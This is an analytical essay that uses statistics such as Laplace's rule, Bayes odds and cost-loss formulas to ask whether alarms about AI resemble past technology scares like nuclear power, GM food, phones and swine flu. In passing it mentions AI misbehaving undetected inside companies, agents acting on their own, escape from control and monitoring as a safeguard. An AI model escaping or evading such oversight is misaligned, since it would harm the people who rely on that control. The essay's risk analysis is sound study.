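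In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside those companies to reach nearly the opposite view. He compared the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time in METR's tests and in real work at the two companies. The estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as the figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the figure for Google. Part of the reason is that developers can more easily train a model intensively on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, than on tasks that need judgment.

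METR's own tests show the same weakness. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on the test-design task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

Reactor operators also had information that the public lacked, but a large release of radioactive material is hard to hide. Scientists in Sweden detected the fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted the accident. An AI model that behaves badly inside a company leaves no such trace outside the company.

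### Whether worry grew as evidence came in

Climate experts' confidence and concern grew together. In 1995 the IPCC found that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. It called human influence the likely main cause of recent warming in 2001, the very likely cause in 2007 and the extremely likely cause in 2013. By 2021 it considered human responsibility for warming unequivocal. Experts on GM food instead became less concerned, as feeding trials and decades of use did not produce the feared illnesses. Most phone researchers also became less worried about brain tumours, though the dispute continues because of the animal evidence.

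The trend for AI is less clear. Some prominent researchers became much more worried. In an essay on why experts disagree about AI, the physicist Michael Nielsen quotes Geoffrey Hinton as taking the existential risk seriously "as I now do", which implies that he once did not. But the median estimate in the large surveys of AI researchers hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, and later surveys used different questions and respondents.

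Most of the evidence since then concerns what AI can do, which has repeatedly exceeded expectations. A METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January and found them much too conservative by the following month (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). This is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but a sceptic can accept it and still expect people to stay in charge. Climate scientists who doubted the theory could less easily accept new evidence and remain sceptical, because the warming they were measuring was itself the harm.

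### A hazard that keeps changing

A safety record is most useful when the technology stays the same. A GM maize variety has much the same altered genes in its tenth year of sale as in its first, and a reactor design may stay in use for half a century. Phones have changed more, but 5G still uses radio waves whose photons are far too weak to break DNA. Researchers can therefore apply findings about earlier versions to later ones, with some care.

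Developers replace leading AI models within months, and the new ones can do things the old ones could not. If a model cannot break into a computer network, a billion uses without a break-in provide little evidence about a successor that can. Safety researchers can still learn from older models, for example by checking whether a type of misbehaviour becomes more or less common as models improve. But they have to assume the pattern will continue, whereas a reactor operator can often rely on the same machine behaving as it did before.

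The word "AI" adds to the problem. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that play chess, predict the shapes of proteins, transcribe speech and generate text. Treating these as one technology can lead to unwarranted reassurance or alarm. The safety of a chess program is no evidence that an agent with access to a company's servers is safe, and progress in predicting protein shapes does not show that AI agents are becoming harder to control.

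The risk from climate change also changes over time, growing as carbon dioxide accumulates. But scientists can estimate how much warming another ton of carbon dioxide will cause, while nobody can predict which abilities the next AI model will have or how it will behave once it has them.

### How much the economy depends on it

Dependence makes a technology harder to give up if the warnings prove right, though it does not make the technology more dangerous. Europe could refuse most GM crops at little immediate cost because its farmers were not yet using them. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, so decades of warnings have not stopped emissions from rising. Many people who worried about phones bought them anyway.

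Nuclear power is in between. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an analysis linking Three Mile Island to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, countries were over 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants. Utilities had alternatives, mainly coal and gas. CNAS fears that one large AI disaster could have a similar effect on AI, and therefore argues for taking precautions early.

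AI is becoming harder to give up. About half of Americans already use chatbots, and withdrawing them would be expensive and unpopular. Nobody yet depends on models that companies have not built, so if the alarm is justified, it would be much cheaper to restrict the next generation of AI before businesses reorganise around it. But early restrictions would also do harm if the alarm is mistaken, as the delay to Golden Rice did, because people would go without benefits and might never know it.

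### Warnings from companies that profit

In the older cases, the companies that sold the product usually said it was safe. Reactor builders, seed companies and phone makers all had a financial reason to calm the public, as did oil companies. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found in 2023 that 63 to 83 percent of the global warming projections by Exxon's own scientists from 1977 to 2003 were accurate, while the company emphasised doubt in public.

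AI companies often do the reverse. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up. On the same day Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development.

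Courts and historians tend to believe admissions that go against the speaker's interest. An oil executive who warned about the climate would have seemed credible because the warning would have hurt sales. A warning about AI less obviously hurts an AI company, because saying that a product might one day overpower humanity also implies that it is extraordinarily capable, which may attract investors, customers and staff. In 2023 Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fears of extinction to bring about rules that would burden their smaller competitors, especially those that give their models away.

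Critics also say that the companies' actions don't match their words. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compares Altman's warning to a headline in a satirical newspaper, since Altman runs one of the companies responsible for that fast progress. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticizes Amodei for expecting "powerful AI" within one or two years while wanting governments to begin with laws that only require companies to disclose information, and to consider stricter rules later. If his timetable was right, governments would have little time to add the stricter rules.

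Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI is catastrophically dangerous, and that company heads would warn of danger 80 percent of the time if it were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not, because warnings are good publicity. By Bayes' rule, hearing a warning should raise their estimate only from 5 to 6.6 percent. If company heads would warn only 10 percent of the time when there was no danger, a warning should raise the estimate to about 30 percent. The charge of hype, if correct, is therefore a reason to give the warnings little weight, but not evidence that AI is safe.

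Warnings deserve more weight when the companies giving them give something up as well. Landymore reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and its *alignment*, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones. In a fast-moving industry these delays are real but small sacrifices, and better security also protects the company's most valuable property. Under OpenAI's proposal, its competitors would accept limits too, so OpenAI would give up less than if it stopped alone. The reason could be self-interest, or that a company in a race can't accept any other kind of limit.

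Nielsen thinks self-interest is too easy an explanation for either side's views. He writes that many people who worry about AI have given up fortunes to work on safety, and that those who dismiss the danger want to stay alive as much as anyone. He also quotes Altman, who called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence a few months before co-founding OpenAI. Altman had no AI company to advertise then, although he may already have been planning one. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has spent most of his career at a university.

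If financial interest is a reason to discount Altman's alarm, it is also a reason to discount reassurance from people who invest in AI. Marc Andreessen, who has compared concern about AI extinction to an apocalyptic cult, runs a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, and Ng founds and funds AI businesses. The safest course is to rely more on researchers who have less to gain, but they are divided too.

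### The case for neither class

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton has said it might be sensible to stop developing such systems. Bengio has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20 percent. LeCun has called talk of existential risk "preposterous" and expects people to keep superintelligent machines under control. All three know how the technology works, so a lack of technical knowledge cannot explain their disagreement. Nielsen attributes it to different assumptions about what far more capable systems would do and how well society would respond.

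Calling AI either a dread technology or a climate-like hazard assumes that experts share a view that can be compared with the public's. When radiation specialists rated the risk of nuclear waste lower than the public did, their average fairly summarized what most of them thought. But Bengio puts the risk from AI at 20 percent and LeCun puts it at nearly zero, so an average of their estimates would represent neither view.

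The split among famous scientists may exaggerate the division in the field, since journalists seek out people with strong views. In the surveys, many researchers give answers between the extremes, and a median of about 5 percent is far from LeCun's position. One could therefore call the experts moderately worried as a group. But AI researchers are less worried than the public about jobs and more worried about some kinds of bias, so which group is more alarmed depends on the danger.

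Some writers reject both comparisons because they expect AI to develop differently. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. Electricity still kills people, but societies reduced the danger with fuses, wiring rules and inspections. On this view, asking whether the public is too afraid of AI in general is about as meaningful as asking whether it is too afraid of electricity.

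Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed this position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and advanced AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends mainly on how fast people and organisations can change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but patients will still have to wait for clinical trials. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

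Kapoor and his colleagues do not conclude that AI is safe. They take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it, and they want a range of defences besides making the models themselves behave well. They think the most neglected defence is *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Better resilience would help whether an attack on a hospital's computers came from a criminal using AI or from an AI agent acting on its own.

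The weak point of their argument is that the delays they describe protect people only from uses of AI that have to pass through slow institutions. A criminal can use a new hacking tool without the kind of approval a hospital needs to use a new drug. Nielsen makes a related objection. He thinks the main danger is that AI will give many more people the knowledge to create destructive technologies, rather than that it will escape control. If so, slow adoption by businesses and governments would offer little protection, and might delay their defences.

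*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that AI is better compared to nuclear winter than to a sudden nuclear attack. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause harvests to fail, and the damage would spread through many connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. The comparison fits disinformation and the loss of trust better than it fits a single AI system seizing power. It also poses a problem for anyone who wants firm evidence before acting, because scientists know nuclear winter only from models and from smaller events such as volcanic eruptions and large fires.

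Any such comparison can mislead. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, warn of an "analogy trap" in AI policy, where treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure leads to overlapping and contradictory rules. They are writing about regulation, but the same mistake is possible when judging danger. Someone who thinks of AI as a product, like GM maize, will look for a record of injuries, while someone who thinks of it as a change to the environment, like rising carbon dioxide, will look for a trend. AI has a short record of incidents and a steep trend in ability, but neither measures the chance of a catastrophe.

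## What past false alarms can show about AI

AI's record of incidents is too short for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, so optimists often argue from past alarms about other technologies, most of which proved exaggerated.

### The argument at its best

The longest list of failed predictions comes from James Lewis, then a senior vice president of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by CSIS, he describes AI as "the latest in a series of panics". In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but an age of obesity followed. In the early 1970s writers thought the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. In 2019 a pundit expected the next pandemic to kill tens of millions of people in a short time, but Lewis puts the toll of Covid-19 at 7 million over three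 years.

Lewis thinks such alarms keep coming because the atom bomb taught people to expect science to end the world, and because frightening stories draw larger audiences than happy ones. This strengthens his argument, because if people would raise an alarm whether or not a danger existed, the alarm is little evidence of danger.

Yann LeCun suspects a financial motive as well. Fortune (2026) reports that he called warnings of an AI job apocalypse "extremely destructive" and told people not to listen to chief executives, who gain when their products seem powerful. According to the blogger algon33, he has compared fears of AI doom to past fears about coffee.

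Andrew Ng argues that false alarms do harm, and that fear of nuclear power led to deaths. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he also blames that fear for a massive increase in carbon emissions and accuses oil companies of spreading it for years. He respects people who sincerely believe that AI may cause extinction, but not organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI.

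Three points together make a better argument than any list of failed predictions: alarms about new technology have rarely come true on the scale people feared, people have reasons to raise them even when there is no danger, and acting on a false alarm can kill people. Someone who accepts all three should demand strong evidence before restricting AI.

But two of Lewis's own examples weaken his case. His figure of 7 million includes only the Covid-19 deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was not far wrong. Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he considers the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. Nobody has fought a full-scale nuclear war, so the feared catastrophe hasn't happened there either, yet he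 thinks the danger was real. The lack of a catastrophe so far therefore doesn't by itself show that a technology is harmless.

### Coffee and the choice of examples

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the coffee comparison proves almost nothing, because everybody already knows that some fears turn out to be groundless. He argues that to use past panics as a guide, optimists would have to show that panics are more common than dangers people ignored. His examples of ignored dangers include the painkiller OxyContin, al-Qaeda and the tensions in Europe before the First World War.

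How someone found an example also affects how strong the evidence is. Alexander imagines a person arguing that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If the war depends on a hundred such factors, Russia is bound to be ahead on some of them, so anyone who looks for a Russian advantage will find one. The tanks would be weak evidence if the person had come across them by chance, and almost none if the person had gone looking for Russian advantages. By the same reasoning, the false alarm about coffee is poor evidence about AI when it comes from someone who was looking for false alarms.

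Alexander admits that his own side makes the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But experts have also correctly called some things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines. Alexander also concedes that hardly anyone has compared the number of panics with the number of ignored dangers, and that insisting on such a count would rule out most public debate.

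A commenter on Astral Codex Ten proposed a better version of the optimistic argument, which is that most threats people play up for their own gain do not materialise. This rule of thumb is useful for judging a salesman's warnings, and it fits LeCun's complaint about chief executives. It is less useful for judging the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, who left his job at Google to speak freely.

Coffee is also an odd example of a false alarm. King Charles II tried to close England's coffee houses in 1675 because he thought they encouraged sedition, and Alexander notes that people did later use coffee houses to organise revolutions in England and France. Algon33 finds the same pattern in other old warnings. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people worse at memorising poems. The people who gave these warnings were often right by their own values, but they exaggerated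 the damage and overlooked the benefits, which algon33 thinks made the changes worthwhile.

This is a fair correction to the idea that past alarmists were fools, but algon33 chose the examples too. Many other alarms were wrong about the facts, including the fear that GM food would poison the people who ate it. The observation about values also has little bearing on an AI catastrophe. Later generations could decide that cheap cloth was worth the loss of weavers' jobs, but few people, whatever their values, would accept the deaths of a tenth of humanity in exchange for progress.

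### How much four cases can show, or fifty

The four older technologies can be treated as a reference class, with a catastrophe again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity. None of the four has caused one. If each technology has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the formula for feeding trials in which no rat falls ill also gives the highest plausible value of p here, at 95 percent confidence. For four cases:

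(1 − p)^4 = 0.05, so p ≈ 53 percent

In other words, four technologies without a catastrophe are compatible with a class in which half of all technologies end in one. For a best guess instead of an upper limit, forecasters often use a rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an outcome has occurred s times in n cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

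After four cases with no catastrophes, Laplace's rule puts the chance of catastrophe in the next case at 1 in 6, or 17 percent. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. A common alternative, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more initial weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent.

| Cases without a catastrophe | Upper limit (95 percent confidence) | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys' rule |
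|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| 18 | 15% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

With only four cases, the estimate depends heavily on which rule is used. Fifty false alarms would support optimism much better, but even they would not refute the worried experts, whose median estimate of 5 percent by 2100 is below the upper limit for 50 cases. For 50 cases, Laplace's rule gives 1.9 percent, close to the 2.13 percent that superforecasters gave in 2022. Optimists would need about 300 cases to lower the upper limit to 1 percent.

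The cases would also have to be independent. Many alarms share the same campaigners, newspapers and habits of thought, so 50 of them may provide only as much information as 10 unrelated ones. In that case, the upper limit rises to 26 percent and Laplace's estimate to 8 percent.

A bigger problem is that none of the four cases is a technology that people feared would endanger humanity and went on to use, so the cases can't show whether such fears come true. Nobody expected mobile phones or GM food to kill a tenth of humanity, and even fierce opponents of nuclear reactors feared hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths. Only grey goo was supposed to threaten everyone, and nobody has built it. Freitas-Groff, who collected the reference classes that gave such a wide range of probabilities for AI, describes superhuman AI as "in a real sense unprecedented".

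A small reference class can also make a danger look more likely than it is. In early 1976 a new strain of influenza, which the press called swine flu, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. American health officials had in mind the epidemics of 1918, 1946, 1957 and 1968. After four epidemics in four cases, Laplace's rule would give a fifth a probability of 83 percent, leaving a 17 percent chance of no epidemic, which is what happened.

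### Cases that people chose because they ended well

A list of only false alarms cannot show how often alarms are false, so a better list would include every alarm from some period, whether or not it proved true. The sociologist Allan Mazur came close to this in a book reviewed in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took 31 American controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list that the researcher Edward Lawless published in 1977. After judging them against a further generation of research, Mazur found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

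Mazur judged 58 percent of the 31 warnings valid, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 74 percent. Even the low end of that range contradicts the idea that alarms about technology are nearly always false. However, Mazur counted a warning as valid if the threat to health was real, and none of the 31 technologies killed a tenth of humanity. His cases therefore suggest that people who raise an alarm have often found a real hazard, but not that such hazards turn into catastrophes.

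Hansen and Tickner started from a list that should have favoured the optimists. For an earlier volume, the European Environment Agency had invited industry representatives to send in examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, and it received none that were suitable. Hansen, Tickner and their colleagues then searched the literature, including books by critics of regulation, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction. These are their verdicts:

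| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer, radon in houses |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, GM organisms |
| The alarm led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, Three Mile Island |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
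| Governments regulated a risk that did not exist | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, the sweetener saccharin |

Almost a third of these supposed false alarms were about real dangers. Critics said that acid rain did little or no harm to American forests, for example, but a US government programme found in 1996 that it had damaged sensitive spruce and fir forests in the eastern mountains.

However, four is much too low a count of false alarms for the question about AI. Hansen and Tickner were interested in unnecessary regulation, so they left out the scare over the MMR vaccine, which was completely false but led no government to restrict the vaccine. They also required strong evidence of safety before calling an alarm false. More reassuring evidence on phones and GM food has appeared since then, and many scientists would now move both out of the unsettled group. Hansen and Tickner also wanted to defend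 precaution against its critics, just as some of the critics wanted to discredit it.

### When the experts are alarmed too

The dread class is defined as technologies that worried experts much less than the public. Many AI researchers are worried, so a base rate from that class needs adjusting before it applies to AI.

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here with odds. A probability of 1.9 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 51. The adjustment is:

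new odds = old odds × (chance of expert alarm if the danger is real ÷ chance of expert alarm if it is not)

Mazur's cases give a rough idea of how large the ratio in brackets might be. Warnings from scientists doing normal research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. If 80 percent of the scientists' warnings and 40 percent of the others were true, which would fit his overall total, the odds would be 4 to 1 for a scientist's warning and 2 to 3 for the others, a sixfold difference. But AI experts are divided, and a divided field might be only twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If researchers would be just as worried either way, because the subject attracts worried people, the ratio is 1 and their alarm doesn't change the odds that the danger is real.

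| Starting estimate | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% (from 50 cases) | 1.9% | 3.8% | 10.5% |
| 17% (from 4 cases) | 17% | 29% | 55% |

The ratios are guesses, but the table shows how much the estimate depends on them. An optimist who starts from 50 false alarms and gives the experts modest weight arrives at about 4 percent, close to the experts' median of 5 percent. Averaging an adjusted estimate with that median would count the experts' worry twice.

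Optimists can reply that experts raise false alarms too. In 1976 President Gerald Ford asked leading influenza and public health specialists whether to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. They voted unanimously for it, but the epidemic never came. The geneticists who feared in 1974 that altered bacteria would infect people were also wrong. These examples are a reason to choose a ratio nearer 2 than 6. A ratio of 1 would be right only if experts' alarms were no more reliable than anyone else's, and Mazur found that they were more reliable. He also found that heavy news coverage made a warning neither more nor less likely to be true, so the amount of hype about AI is a poor guide to whether warnings about it are true.

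### Disasters that would have left no witnesses

Every surviving civilisation will find that its past alarms about extinction were false, however dangerous its history was, because nobody would be left to record a true one. If 1,000 worlds each developed four technologies, and each technology had a 50 percent chance of destroying everyone on its world, about 62 worlds would survive, and historians on all of them would record four false alarms. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that risk estimates based on the historical record are systematically too low for any disaster that would have killed all the observers. They had natural events in mind, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions.

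In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the record is not biased in this way. One way to support this view is to add to the example another 1,000 worlds, in which each technology has only a 1 percent chance of destroying everyone. About 961 of them survive, and their historians also record four false alarms. A person who knows only that their world has survived four technologies is about 15 times more likely to live in one of these safer worlds than in one of the original ones. Survival is then evidence of safety, although philosophers disagree about whether people may use their own existence as evidence in this way.

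Another approach is to look for evidence that is not distorted by our own survival. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the age of the Earth. If cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late, so such disasters must happen less than about once in a billion years. The disasters they considered include a hostile race of robots colonising space, but the limit applies only to robots that arrive from elsewhere, not to AI that people build.

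For these technologies, the objection that no one would survive to record an extinction is weaker than it first appears, because it affects only estimates of complete extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of witnesses, and the historical record contains no such disaster caused by a new technology. Even a class of technologies dangerous enough to cause extinction would probably also produce some partial disasters that people survived.

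### Warnings that prevented the harm

Some alarms seem false only because people acted on them. In the 1990s programmers warned that older software, which stored years as two digits, would mistake the year 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent years and billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Scientists warned that gases in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, and in 1987 countries agreed to phase them out. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten observes that people who doubt climate change now cite both episodes as false alarms by experts.

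Such cases can change a base rate considerably. If five of 50 apparent false alarms were real dangers that people averted, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next alarm is real at 6 in 52, or 11.5 percent, compared with 1.9 percent if all 50 were groundless. A government deciding whether to respond needs the 11.5 percent figure, because it estimates how often the danger is real. The 1.9 percent figure estimates how often disaster follows once people have responded.

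It is hard to tell how many alarms fall into this group. A third reader recalls that small businesses making up, by his estimate, a quarter of the economy had made no repairs before 2000. He expected serious damage, but very little happened to them either. They may have run standard software that its makers had already fixed, or the danger may have been smaller than programmers thought.

Among the older technologies, the objection applies best to nuclear power, because public pressure may have helped make accidents rarer after Chernobyl. It hardly applies to phones, which billions of people used despite the warnings. GM food is a mixed case. Safety tests caught the soybean containing a Brazil nut allergen, but Americans ate the approved crops for decades without the illnesses that opponents predicted.

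If past disasters were averted because people acted on warnings, an optimist could reasonably hope that people will respond to the alarm about AI in time as well. But that hope depends on people taking the alarm seriously, so the record is not a reason to ignore it.

### Acting on a low probability

Even an alarm that is probably false can be worth acting on. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain this with the fable of the shepherd boy whom the villagers stop believing. If they respond to a cry of "Wolf!", they lose some working time, at a cost C. If they stay at home and the wolf is real, they lose sheep worth L. With p as the probability that there is a wolf, the boy should raise the alarm whenever:

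p > C ÷ L

Suppose that when a shepherd boy cries wolf, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. An alarm then costs the village $60, and an attack would cost it $600. The boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, so up to 90 percent of his alarms could be false even if he does his job perfectly. We should expect good warnings about rare but severe disasters to produce a long record of false alarms.

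The swine flu programme of 1976 is a real example. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million, while the epidemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented all the damage from an epidemic like the one in 1968, vaccinating everyone would have been worthwhile at any probability of such an epidemic above 3.5 percent, or about 7 percent if it could have prevented half the damage. The final bill was higher, including about $100 million for lawsuits and legal costs. The vaccine also seemed to cause a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, with six deaths, and officials stopped the programme after vaccinating 40 million people. Hansen and Tickner count it as a false alarm, but doubt that the decision was wrong given what scientists knew at the time.

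One good reply from optimists is that the formula can justify almost any precaution if L, the size of the loss, is large enough. Someone who treats extinction as an infinite loss would have to act on any probability above zero, however far-fetched the scenario. The formula is sensible only when some evidence supports the probability and the precaution would prevent the loss.

The other reply is that false alarms also do harm, because people stop listening. Roulston and Smith added this effect to their model by assuming that the share of people who obey a warning equals the probability at which forecasters issue one. If forecasters warn at 10 percent, only 10 percent of people respond. When precautions cost little compared with the loss, the best threshold under this assumption rises to about 58 percent, close to the 60 percent that Britain's weather service used for early warnings of severe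 weather. Roulston and Smith chose the assumption partly because it made the mathematics simple, and they say that little is known about how people really respond. But their result supports the complaint that exaggerated warnings about today's AI could make people ignore a justified one later, which is a better argument for careful warnings than for silence.

### The costs of restraint and of misplaced calm

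If AI is another dread technology, governments have reason to distrust expensive restrictions. Lewis thinks norms for responsible AI are useless at best, and that turning them into law could stifle economies and hurt the poor more than the elites. Ng would restrict harmful uses of AI but not its development. He fears a bad law in one American state could hold back AI everywhere, so he supports a White House proposal to override state limits on development.

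Even if AI belonged to the dread class, restraint might still be worthwhile, because the base rate leaves a small chance of catastrophe. The answer also depends on how much restraint would reduce that chance and how many people it would harm, for example by delaying new medicines. For an AI catastrophe that killed 800 million people, the table gives the probability above which restraint would prevent more deaths than it caused.

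| Deaths caused by restraint | If restraint cuts the risk by a tenth | If restraint cuts the risk by half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| 10 million | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 50 million | 62.5% | 12.5% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1.9 percent and someone who puts it at 5 percent would disagree about only one of these six cases, the one in which restraint leads to 10 million deaths and halves the risk. Both would accept restraint that led to a million deaths and reject it if it led to 50 million. Policy may therefore depend less on which class AI belongs to than on whether precautions work. These calculations include only deaths and no other harms or benefits, and the case for restraint would be stronger if the catastrophe killed everyone.

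AI Impacts, which ran the large survey of AI researchers, has studied technologies that societies held back despite large potential gains. One is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. According to Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only $1 billion to $10 billion, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most research on it. Another is the human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. Korzekwa's figures are rough, and he is unsure who could have profited from these technologies, so the temptation to use them may have been weaker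 than the totals suggest.

Mistaken restraint can also last a long time, as it did with nuclear power, although Hansen and Tickner think governments can quickly notice and correct unnecessary regulation. The cost of building reactors fell with experience until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then raised costs and reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. In addition to the deaths from replacing closed reactors with fossil fuels, the alarm may have left reactors more expensive and less safe than they would otherwise have been.

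It is unclear whether regulators tend to be too cautious or too lax. Korzekwa points out that the public blames them when they approve something that goes wrong, but gives them little credit when an approved product does well. Hansen and Tickner describe a pressure not to acknowledge hazards, because an agency that does so has to act and the industry may sue it. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on whether the companies or their critics are better organised. AI companies have plenty of money for lawsuits and lobbying, so AI regulators may be less cautious than nuclear regulators.

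The historical cases are evidence against the fear that a society which stopped developing AI would collapse or become a dictatorship. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives the example of American nuclear power, which regulation held back while the rest of the economy kept growing. An American told in 1978 that the country would start and finish no new nuclear plant until 2023 might have expected a war or an economic collapse. (Builders did complete some plants that they had begun earlier.) Alexander disagrees about AI. He put the chance that it would destroy the world at about 20 percent, but thought that a future without it carried a more than 50 percent chance of death or severe decline within a century. AI Impacts considers that far too gloomy, though it concedes that most of its evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years.

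Nuclear power is an imperfect model for restraining AI. The danger from reactors is roughly proportional to their number, so a country that builds half as many avoids about half the risk. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, however, stopping most developers but not all of them might achieve very little. Inspectors may also struggle to tell a data centre that is training a powerful AI model from one that is updating a search engine, whereas they can easily recognise a reactor under construction. But only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, which gives governments a small number of places to apply controls.

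Governments can also prepare for a danger without acting on it fully. In 1976 a member of the American vaccine committee suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That would have avoided almost all the harm from the vaccine, since the epidemic never came. Officials rejected the idea because they thought the flu would spread faster than they could distribute the doses. The equivalent for AI would be to develop the means to test and monitor models and halt their development, but to order a halt only if the evidence of danger grew stronger. This would cost much less than a ban, but it would work only if clear evidence appeared while there was still time to act.
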